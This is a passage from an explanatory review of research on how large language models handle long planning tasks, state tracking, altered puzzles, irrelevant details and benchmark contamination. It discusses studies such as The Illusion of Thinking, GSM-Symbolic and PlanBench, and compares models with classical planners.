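Voting only works if the votes are independent, so like the repeated attempts in LLM-Modulo, it corrects random slips but not persistent misunderstandings. The task must also divide into small steps, each with one recognisable right answer. Here, the researchers supplied the strategy that determines those answers. The result shows that a long sequence of steps is not an obstacle in itself if the scaffold can remove errors as they occur, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could have found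 the strategy.

### Keeping track of a changing state

Most planning tasks require the model to keep track of a situation that changes with every action. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested this ability in 12 models, mainly with puzzles that involve rearranging a row of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. These puzzles need very little search, because swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order always brings the row closer to the target. The main difficulty is remembering the current order.

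GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. With a constant error rate, it would have solved about 47% at 30 swaps and 29% at 50, so its accuracy fell faster than a constant rate would predict. Guo and colleagues fitted a curve to these results in which the error rate rises from 2% per step at the start to 4% by step 20. They inferred these rates from the overall scores rather than measuring errors at each step. A row of eight items never needs more than 28 swaps, so the puzzles that need 30 or more all have longer rows, and row length may account for part of the decline.

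Success rates for the 12 models fell to 50% at between 19 and 31 steps. On puzzles that needed more than 20 steps, the models solved between 17% and 42% on their own and between 76% and 94% with a program that solves the puzzles exactly. The remaining failures came from passing the puzzle to the program or copying out its answer. This gap is an upper limit on what a tool could contribute, since most real tasks have no perfect solver. The reasoning models ran at medium effort and might have handled more steps at higher effort.

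Guo and colleagues attribute the horizon to the transformer architecture. They think transformers get worse at picking out the current state as their own text grows. Their evidence for a fixed ceiling is limited. They trained one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,000 correct solutions, and its score rose by only 0.9 percentage points. That result may reflect the limits of small models more than those of transformers in general. Telling models to reason for longer also barely helped. But the small reasoning model o3-mini had the longest horizon, ahead of the larger o3, which suggests that training and reasoning strategy matter too.

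The range of 19 to 31 steps does not apply to every task, because how many steps a model can manage depends on how much it has to keep track of at each one. Guo and colleagues found similar horizons for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 on state-tracking problems drawn from software repositories, websites and databases. But DeepSeek-R1, which reached even odds at 29 swaps, added more than 100 numbers with at least 80% accuracy in tests by Sinha and colleagues. When adding, a model has to keep track of only the running total, while the swaps require it to keep track of the order of 16 items, which has about 21 trillion possibilities.

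### Counting squares in a corridor

Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, reduced planning to little more than length. In the game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The researchers used only straight corridors with one box, like this one:

```
############
#@   $    .#
############
```

The player (@) has to push the box ($) onto the goal (.), and the only solution without wasted moves is to go right eight times. The corridors were between 5 and 100 squares long and ran in four directions, and each model attempted each corridor eight times. An answer counted only if it matched the correct sequence exactly.

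The three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b, did reasonably well on short corridors but declined rapidly when the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. A corridor offers almost no choices, so a lack of foresight is an unlikely cause. Monti and colleagues think the models mostly miscounted the squares. A small chance of losing count at each square would compound over the length of the corridor, like any other per-step error.

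Letting GPT-5 mini write a PDDL description and pass it to a classical planner improved its results only modestly. Syntax errors occurred in 7 of 320 runs. More often, the planner returned a correct solution for a corridor of the wrong length, because the model had miscounted when it wrote the description.

### Choosing each move in the 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle requires more foresight. It has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a 3 × 3 frame, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves, but a good move often disturbs tiles already in place. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 50 of these puzzles without tools. GPT-5 with reasoning did best, solving 30% when the prompt included three worked examples of a simple search method and 8% when it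 gave only the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in total, and its most common mistake was an illegal move.

The researchers then removed the need to track the state. A program showed the model the current board and the list of legal moves, asked for the best one, made the move, and repeated this up to 50 times. No model solved a single puzzle this way. The models kept returning to earlier positions or chose moves that brought them no closer to the goal.

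This seems to show that the models could not plan, and that bookkeeping was not their only problem. But the model saw only the current board and its previous move, so unless it worked out a complete solution at every turn, it had no plan to follow and no record of the boards it had already visited. GPT-5 did better when it could write a whole solution at once. Meyerson's system also worked one move at a time, and it got a million moves in a row right because it had a strategy that determined the next move from the current position. Splitting a task into single steps helps when the model knows a rule for the next step, but can make results worse when it has to look ahead.

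### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known study of long puzzles comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger while the rules stayed the same:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one.
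- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to change sides by sliding or jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- Blocks World is a version of Blocksworld.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model for each puzzle and size, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. They compared Claude and DeepSeek with versions that don't reason in writing. On small puzzles, these versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did clearly better. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero, which the researchers called a collapse.

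As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they began to write shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, the collapse still came at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills. The paper received wide press coverage, and some commentators treated it as proof that language models cannot reason.

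#### The objections and Apple's replies

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) summarises and tests the two main objections that critics raised. One was that the answers to the largest Hanoi puzzles were too long to write out. The other was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three people, the puzzle is solvable for up to five pairs of actors and agents, but the original experiments also used more pairs, and models scored zero on those unsolvable puzzles.

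The objection about length is right for the largest puzzles. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, 13 discs need about 82,000 tokens, which is more than the limit. The prompt also asked the models to write complete lists of moves while they were still exploring, so even 12 discs might not have fitted. But the token limit can't explain failures at eight discs, where the solution has only 255 moves.

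Apple's researchers answered their critics in an appendix to the November 2025 version of their paper. They removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, and pointed out that the collapse begins at seven or eight. The first wrong move came at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight discs require. They restricted River Crossing to five pairs or fewer, and noted that the models already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. They described the larger cases as having different "puzzle dynamics" but did not say outright that these were unsolvable. They had not allowed tools because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning.

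The models pick each token partly at random, but this is not the main cause of their failures. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed with the randomness switched off, and did so slightly earlier. The model could still have a small chance of being wrong at each move for other reasons.

Their reply about algorithms is less convincing. Critics had suggested that supplying a Hanoi algorithm gives no help because models already know it, so the researchers also supplied one for Checker Jumping and again saw no improvement. But that algorithm just tries every legal move and backtracks at dead ends. A model that follows it still has to do all the searching, so this experiment does not test whether models can carry out a known sequence of steps.

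#### The replication

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each setting. In the Tower of Hanoi, they kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse and began to struggle at four discs. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

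In River Crossing, by contrast, when only solvable puzzles were used, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take 197 crossings. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. Repeating this pattern takes almost no planning. Five pairs in a boat for three have very few valid solutions, and no such simple pattern leads to one. A longer solution is therefore not necessarily harder to find, and the number of pairs is a poor measure of both length and difficulty.

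### How much of the collapse is arithmetic

The Hanoi results look less mysterious if we apply pⁿ to them. Each additional disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and doubling the number of moves squares the probability of success. A model with a constant error rate would get these results:

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
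| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

On a graph of success rate against number of discs, the first model seems to collapse between seven and nine discs, although it works the same way throughout. One of Apple's own results fits this pattern well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight discs and collapsed at nine. A constant error rate that gives 18.2% at eight discs would give about 3% at nine, or less than one success in 25 attempts.

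Sinha and colleagues interpret the Apple results in a similar way. The models followed the correct plan for many moves before they failed, so they evidently knew the plan but made a mistake carrying it out. That would also explain why giving them the Hanoi algorithm didn't help. The replication is consistent with this interpretation. Asking for a few moves at a time shortens each answer, but the model still has to make 255 correct moves in total, and nothing in that set-up corrected its mistakes.

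A constant error rate does not explain every failure. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with 12, which suggests that it may have approached the larger puzzle differently. It also solved five-disc Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed at around the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Errors accumulating over a long plan can't explain such an early failure. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many Hanoi solutions in training but few for River Crossing.

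The falling effort is also hard to interpret. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw it again in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they asked for only a few moves at a time, but not when two copies of the model worked together. Monti and colleagues found the opposite in their corridors, where all three models wrote more as the corridors got longer and often repeated themselves until they reached the limit. Whether effort falls therefore depends on the model and the task.

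### What newer models do

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the Apple experiment to nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and graph colouring, with up to six levels of difficulty. They tested six models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, to GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed at the first few levels of the harder puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems at every level up to the sixth. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed stable on River Crossing, where the other models frequently collapsed.

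On average, scores fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels. Even the best models did poorly on some puzzles. Almost every model failed Sudoku at every level, and GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved only the easiest. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve Rubik's Cube at the highest level, but its scores collapsed at early levels on several other puzzles, so doing well on one kind of puzzle did not mean doing well on the rest.

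The Hanoi table shows that sudden failure need not be a sign of shallow pattern matching, because a program that applied the right algorithm but slipped on 1% of moves would also fail suddenly as discs were added. Utsho and colleagues argue that it is such a sign, and that a model which really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually. Separating the two explanations would require looking at where the first mistakes occur, or plotting success against the number of moves instead of the level of difficulty. The study separates wrong answers from collapses, but it counts any answer that is incomplete or that the checking program cannot read as a collapse, so some collapses may be failures of format and not of reasoning.

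The failures in the Apple study therefore had several causes. The test itself caused all the zero scores on River Crossing with six or more pairs, as well as the failures on Hanoi puzzles whose solutions exceeded the token limit. The Hanoi collapse looks sharp largely because the study measured difficulty by the number of discs. The remaining failures reflect the limits of early 2025 models, which made a mistake within about a hundred moves on a puzzle whose solution they knew and could not find 11 valid moves in a less familiar one.

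Later models can complete much longer sequences. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,000 additions in a single answer, and the strongest models of 2026 have written valid plans of several hundred steps. These models still accumulate errors, but more slowly. A tenfold reduction in the error rate makes plans ten times as long feasible. In Blocksworld, where plan length grows in proportion to the size of the problem, this allows problems ten times as large, but in the Tower of Hanoi it adds only about three discs, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

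## Dependence on familiar wording and problems

Apple's researchers suspected that models failed so early at River Crossing because they had seen few solutions to it in training. Familiarity can also explain why a model does better on one version of a problem than on another, for at least three reasons. The model may have memorised a test question with its answer. It may favour an answer that is common in ordinary text when the correct one is unusual. Or it may use an irrelevant detail because details usually matter in the problems it was trained on.

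### The pull of probable answers

A model learns by predicting text, so it gets the most practice on common tasks and common sentences. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this would affect accuracy even on tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability should not matter. One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The same procedure decodes a shift of 12 or 13, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

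The wrong answer is a fluent English sentence, which suggests how the error arises. The model in effect combines what the coded letters indicate with how common each sentence is. Suppose its decoding favours the right sentence by 10 to 1, but a wrong sentence is 100 times more common. The model then favours the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. If its decoding favoured the right sentence by 10,000 to 1, the model would favour the right one by 100 to 1. Better decoding therefore reduces the bias towards common sentences but does not remove it.

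McCoy and colleagues found effects of this kind in GPT-4 when they varied the task, the answer or the input:

| What varied | Task | Accuracy, common or probable version | Accuracy, rare or improbable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% | 23% |
| Answer | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
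| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

The same team repeated part of the study with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, the model scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters. The gap returned on harder material, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. The probability of the answer still had a large effect, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

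*Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that written guidance on ciphers raised the scores of weaker reasoning models from early 2025, such as o3-mini at low effort. In general, the guidance helped most with uncommon shifts. It is unclear how much the strongest models of late 2026 still depend on familiar text and shifts. An agent can avoid this dependence by running code, because a program shifts letters regardless of what they spell.

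### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, kept the procedure for a task and changed one of its rules. In ordinary arithmetic 35 + 48 is 83, but in base 9 it is 84, because a column carries at nine instead of ten. Anyone who understands carrying can do both. The researchers designed 11 pairs of tasks like this, including ones that used a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

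A model might fail because it overlooks the changed rule, so the researchers also asked an easy question about each changed rule. In base 9, for instance, they asked for the next whole number after a given one (after 18 comes 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks. But GPT-4 and the three other models did consistently worse under the changed rules, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most scores stayed above chance, so the models had some general skill. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed its gap in arithmetic but did not close it.

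The changed tasks may have been harder in themselves. For example, a musician looking for a note in a transposed melody may first recall the melody in its usual key and then convert. But greater difficulty does not easily explain why models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer.

These four models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to the size of the gap today. The gap has probably shrunk but not closed, since replacing names in planning tasks with meaningless ones still lowered the scores of the best models Corrêa and colleagues tested in 2026.

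### One school problem, altered four ways

Most public debate about familiarity has concerned GSM8K, a collection of over 8,000 school arithmetic problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with slots for names and numbers. They generated 50 variants from each template and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

One of their problems illustrates what each alteration should do. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. If F is the number he picks on Friday and S the number on Saturday, the calculation is 3F + S.

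| Alteration | Correct method | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver becomes Maya, and kiwis become lemons | 3F + S | 190 |
| Friday's number becomes 47 and Saturday's 63 | 3F + S | 204 |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average | 3F + S | 190 |
| Oliver threw away five of Sunday's kiwis | 3F + S − 5 | 185 |

The last alteration is an addition for comparison. A model that still answers 190 after the numbers change has probably memorised the answer. If it answers 185 when five of the kiwis are small, it has subtracted those five even though their size doesn't affect the count. Llama 3 8B and the reasoning model o1-mini both made that mistake.

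Most models did slightly worse on questions with new names and numbers, but no extra details, than on the original questions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o hardly changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some test questions were in the models' training data. They also hypothesised that the models imitate reasoning steps from training and cannot reason logically.

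### How much of the drop was real

Two re-analyses found much weaker evidence for a drop. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that 100 original questions give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. When they analysed each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Taken together, the models showed a weak tendency to do worse.

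They also found that the new questions could be harder than the originals. In one template about toys, the original total was 62, but the new versions used totals between 100 and 500. From Phi-3.5-mini's measured error rates on addition, they estimated that it would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9-point drop in the model's overall score, but it comes from a single template, and the others may not have had the same problem.

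Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and allowed for differences in difficulty between templates. Eight models showed a significant change. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the researchers allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Only two models showed a change for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learnt in training.

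Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that someone who has understood a school problem will solve every renamed copy of it, so any variation is a warning sign. They accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions Ivanova and colleagues prefer. Their standard is useful for judging reliability, because users care whether a new name changes the answer. But people who understand a problem also miscopy numbers and forget to carry, so occasional errors are not evidence that a model lacks the method.

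### Memorised test questions

Contamination, the presence of test material in training data, is still a problem even though GSM-Symbolic is weak evidence for it. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the training text may contain a question word for word, a paraphrase of it, the document it came from, or a later discussion of the test. Searching for matching strings misses paraphrases, which can still raise scores, and most developers don't publish their training text anyway.

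Researchers therefore look for signs in a model's answers that it has memorised test questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to reconstruct a wrong option removed from a multiple-choice question. The option's exact wording can't be deduced from the question, so a match suggests that the model has seen the item before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports similar signs for MMLU, a widely used exam covering many subjects. Five of the six models recalled questions and options more or less word for word, and rewording the questions affected their accuracy.

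Contamination matters less for comparing models than for estimating how well any one of them will do. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing each original question with a paraphrase. Wu and colleagues likewise found that models that scored higher on standard tasks usually also scored higher under changed rules. A public benchmark can therefore be a reasonable guide to which of two models is better, even when it overstates how often either will succeed on new questions.

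Memory can also mislead a model when someone changes a famous puzzle. In one, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. This takes seven crossings. If the boat holds all three, one crossing is enough, but a model may still give the seven-crossing answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, mostly because they gave stock solutions or overcomplicated the problem. Prompts that encouraged structured thinking helped, but the models still did worse on the variants. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found the same pattern with puzzles that had been made trivial, even in the newest reasoning models of the time.

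### Irrelevant details

The most striking results in the Apple study came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but isn't, like the one about small kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues called this version GSM-NoOp, for "no operation".

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
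| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse. But statistical tests can't show whether the added clauses were really irrelevant. Someone who mentions five small kiwis in an arithmetic problem may well expect the solver to take them into account.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. With all the clauses included, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses a reasonable solver could safely ignore, and kept only 117. For example, it rejected a remark that three of a player's baskets had later counted as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell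 by zero to two percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe the best models. But GPT-4o, which was in the 2024 study, also did well once the ambiguous clauses were removed, so the improvement cannot come from newer models. Ambiguity probably also explains much of the original drop.

With 117 questions, the experiment could easily miss a real drop of about three points. A language model also chose which clauses to keep, so it may have thrown out some that were clear to people but confusing to models. When Opus 4.6 did the judging, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. Some of Apple's original questions were also quite clear. In one, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay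 $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

Small models still have trouble ignoring irrelevant information. *DAGGER* (2026) added such information to maths problems in Bangla, and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B lost 14 to 20 points. An older 3-billion-parameter model did much worse, falling from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems, but Qwen3-8B wrote about five times as many tokens as standard models.

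### Whether these failures mean that models cannot reason

Sceptics see these failures as part of one pattern. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a review by researchers at Caltech and Stanford, collects examples from social judgement, formal logic, arithmetic and reasoning about the physical world. It groups them into weaknesses that come from how models work, limits in particular fields, and inconsistent answers to slightly altered questions. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the review as evidence that reasoning remains a core problem despite enormous spending, and that developers should look for alternatives to language models.

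As a collection of failures, the review shows that many kinds exist, but not how common each one is or whether the next model will share it. It also explicitly leaves open whether models reason as people do. Since it was published, models have produced computer-checked proofs for problems that had been open for decades or longer, so a general claim that they cannot reason is hard to defend. A much more defensible claim is that a model can solve very hard problems and still fail on an easy one that resembles something it has memorised.

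People also make mistakes on altered problems. Wu and colleagues expect that people short of time would also do worse under unfamiliar rules, but think they could adapt given long enough. But *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave people and models ordinary questions in the form of riddles, and found systematic differences between the two. The riddle format led models to use unsuitable strategies. If models and people fail on different questions, a user's sense of what is easy is an unreliable guide to where a model will fail.

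### Building a test from fresh variants

A score on one wording estimates performance on that wording. To measure whether a model can apply a rule, a tester needs new questions that follow the same rule, and a program can generate them. For the kiwi problem it needs only a text with slots and three lines:

```
friday   = random whole number from 20 to 80
saturday = random whole number from 20 to 80
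answer   = 3 * friday + saturday
```

The studies above suggest several precautions:

- Draw numbers from a range that includes the original values, so that the new questions don't involve harder arithmetic.
- Change names, numbers and irrelevant details in separate sets. If everything changes at once, a lower score doesn't reveal the cause.
- Ask several people to solve the questions with added details, and drop any on which they reasonably disagree.
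- If a rule has changed, include a simple question that checks whether the model has noticed.
- Generate the questions after the model's training has ended and keep them private. New numbers in a published template may still be familiar, because the model may know the template.

It is also better to write many templates than to generate many variants of a few. If a model misunderstands one template, it will probably fail most of its variants, so each extra variant adds little information. With T templates, m variants of each, and a correlation ρ between a model's results on variants of the same template, the test is worth about

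Tm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. If ρ is 0.5, then 100 templates with 50 variants each are worth only about 196 independent questions. The same 5,000 questions spread over 500 templates are worth about 909. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) ran into this limit with variants of GSM8K problems. Its estimates stayed imprecise because they rested on 100 templates, however many questions each one produced.

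### What drop counts as evidence

A model whose true accuracy is 90% will usually score between 84% and 96% on 100 questions. If it takes two unrelated 100-question tests, its scores must differ by about eight points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Testing the original and a variant of the same problem is more precise, because it removes most of the differences in difficulty between problems. Suppose a tester has n pairs, and the model solves only the original in b of them and only the variant in c. The drop is (b − c)/n, and the 95% margin of error is roughly

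1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 200 pairs, b = 24 and c = 8, the drop is 8 points, give or take 5.4, so it is probably real. If b = 18 and c = 14, the drop is 2 points, give or take 5.5. That result is compatible with no drop or a drop of 7 points, so it would be a mistake to report that the model is insensitive to wording. Someone who tests 20 models at the usual 5% level should also expect about one to show a "significant" change by chance.

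Once a drop is clearly real, the tester has to find its cause before predicting performance on other tasks. Długosz and colleagues did this by changing how models wrote their answers. The small model Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote code that a computer ran, which suggests that weak arithmetic caused it. Such a drop should matter little in a job where the model has a calculator. A calculator would not help with a tendency to act on irrelevant details, which could matter a great deal to someone who gives a model a long email thread and asks what the customer owes.

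## Finding a plan from start to goal

A model can apply every rule of a task correctly, track the state without error, and still fail, because the rules don't determine which of the allowed actions to take. Unless it has a method for determining the right action, it has to search, exploring possible actions and their consequences before committing to a plan.

### What search demands

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them. The corridors in SokoBench left the player almost nothing to decide, but even a small room is different:

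```
#####
#@  #
# $.#
#   #
#####
```

The player (@) has to push the box ($) onto the goal (.), and the solution is to go down and then right. Suppose the player goes right and then down instead. Both moves are legal, but the second pushes the box onto the bottom row. To push it back up, the player would have to stand below it, where there is a wall. The box can slide along the bottom row but never reach the goal. This is a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. As *PACE* (2026) points out, a mistake in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable, whereas a player can undo any move in a sliding-tile puzzle.

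A solver therefore has to propose an action, predict the resulting state, recognise whether that state is a dead end, and if so back up and try something else. Recognising dead ends is often the hardest part. A box stuck in a corner is easy to spot, but the effects of other mistakes appear only many moves later.

### How a classical planner searches

A classical planner keeps a list of the states it has reached and the actions that led to each one. It picks a state from the list, applies every allowed action, adds the resulting states, and repeats until it reaches the goal. It can easily return to an earlier state because the earlier states are still on the list.

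A task usually has far too many states for the planner to check them all, so it starts with the most promising. It ranks them with a heuristic, an estimate of how many actions remain. Many planners calculate this estimate by solving a simplified task in which facts never stop being true. In the simplified version of Blocksworld, for example, the hand still counts as empty after it picks up a block.

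Such estimates are quick to compute but can mislead the planner. In the Spanner domain, described in *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (2022), a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners and tightens nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once, so if there are as many nuts as spanners, leaving one behind creates a dead end. A person would simply tell the worker to pick up every spanner. But in the simplified task a used spanner is still usable, so one seems enough for all the nuts and the heuristic gives the planner no reason to collect more. According to *Learning Classical Planning Strategies with Policy Gradient* (2018), the designers of Spanner intended it to work badly with this kind of heuristic.

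### How a reasoning model searches in text

A reasoning model has to write possible actions, their results and any revisions to its plan into its chain of thought, and find them there later, because it has no separate list of states.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) includes a summary of how Gemini 3 Pro solved a Blocksworld problem with 50 blocks. The goal was to put block b3 on block b16. The model listed the seven blocks above b3 by looking up which block was on b3, then which was on that one, and so on. It found the three above b16 in the same way. It then moved all ten to the table, picked up b3 and stacked it on b16. This took 22 actions, the fewest possible. When the model succeeded, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, which suggests that it works through a plan one step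 at a time.

The summary includes no rejected alternatives, and this problem didn't require any. Alternatives matter more in a game against an opponent. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the moves that models considered while playing four-in-a-row. The models looked fewer moves ahead than people did. How far ahead a model looked also didn't help explain how well it played, after controlling for the number of alternatives it considered. Human experts, by contrast, owe their skill mainly to looking further ahead. A long chain of thought is therefore not good evidence that a model searched many moves ahead.

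### From PlanBench to o1

Valmeekam and colleagues created PlanBench in 2022 because most earlier tests used everyday tasks, where a model might recall a plan instead of working one out. Its best-known part is a set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best model without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. When misleading words replaced the usual ones in the same problems, no model without reasoning training reached 5%. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt explained what each word stood for.

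They also tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. One test used obfuscation, which replaces every meaningful name with a random string but leaves the task's structure unchanged.

| Test | Result for o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld, three to five blocks | 97.8% solved |
| The same problems with misleading words | 52.8% solved |
| The same problems, obfuscated | 37.3% solved |
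| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks, plans of 20 to 40 actions | 23.6% solved |
| Impossible Blocksworld problems | 27% recognised as impossible |

A constant error rate per step can't explain the result on larger problems. Even if their plans were five times as long on average, a model that solves 97.8% of the small problems should still solve about 89% of the large ones (0.978⁵). One possible reason for the lower result is that o1-preview seemed to have a limit on how much it could reason about each problem, since its token use levelled off as the problems got harder.

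Lack of search can't explain the failures on impossible problems. The researchers had added a condition that contradicted the rest of the goal, so a careful reader could have spotted the conflict without trying any actions. In 54% of cases, o1-preview wrote a full plan anyway. It also declared 11.5% of the solvable obfuscated problems impossible.

The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each. The reasoning model took between 40 seconds and two minutes on each and cost $42 per hundred problems.

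### Newer models against classical planners

The small PlanBench problems are now too easy to show much about the best models. Corrêa and colleagues built a much harder test, which they first described in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* and extended in May 2026. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. The largest tasks had 477 blocks in one domain and 470 lift passengers in another.

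Each model received the PDDL files, general instructions, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt at each task and no tools. The validator VAL checked the plans, and any valid plan counted, however long. Three classical planners served as baselines. One, LAMA, had 30 minutes and one processor core for each task.

| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved when obfuscated |
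|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

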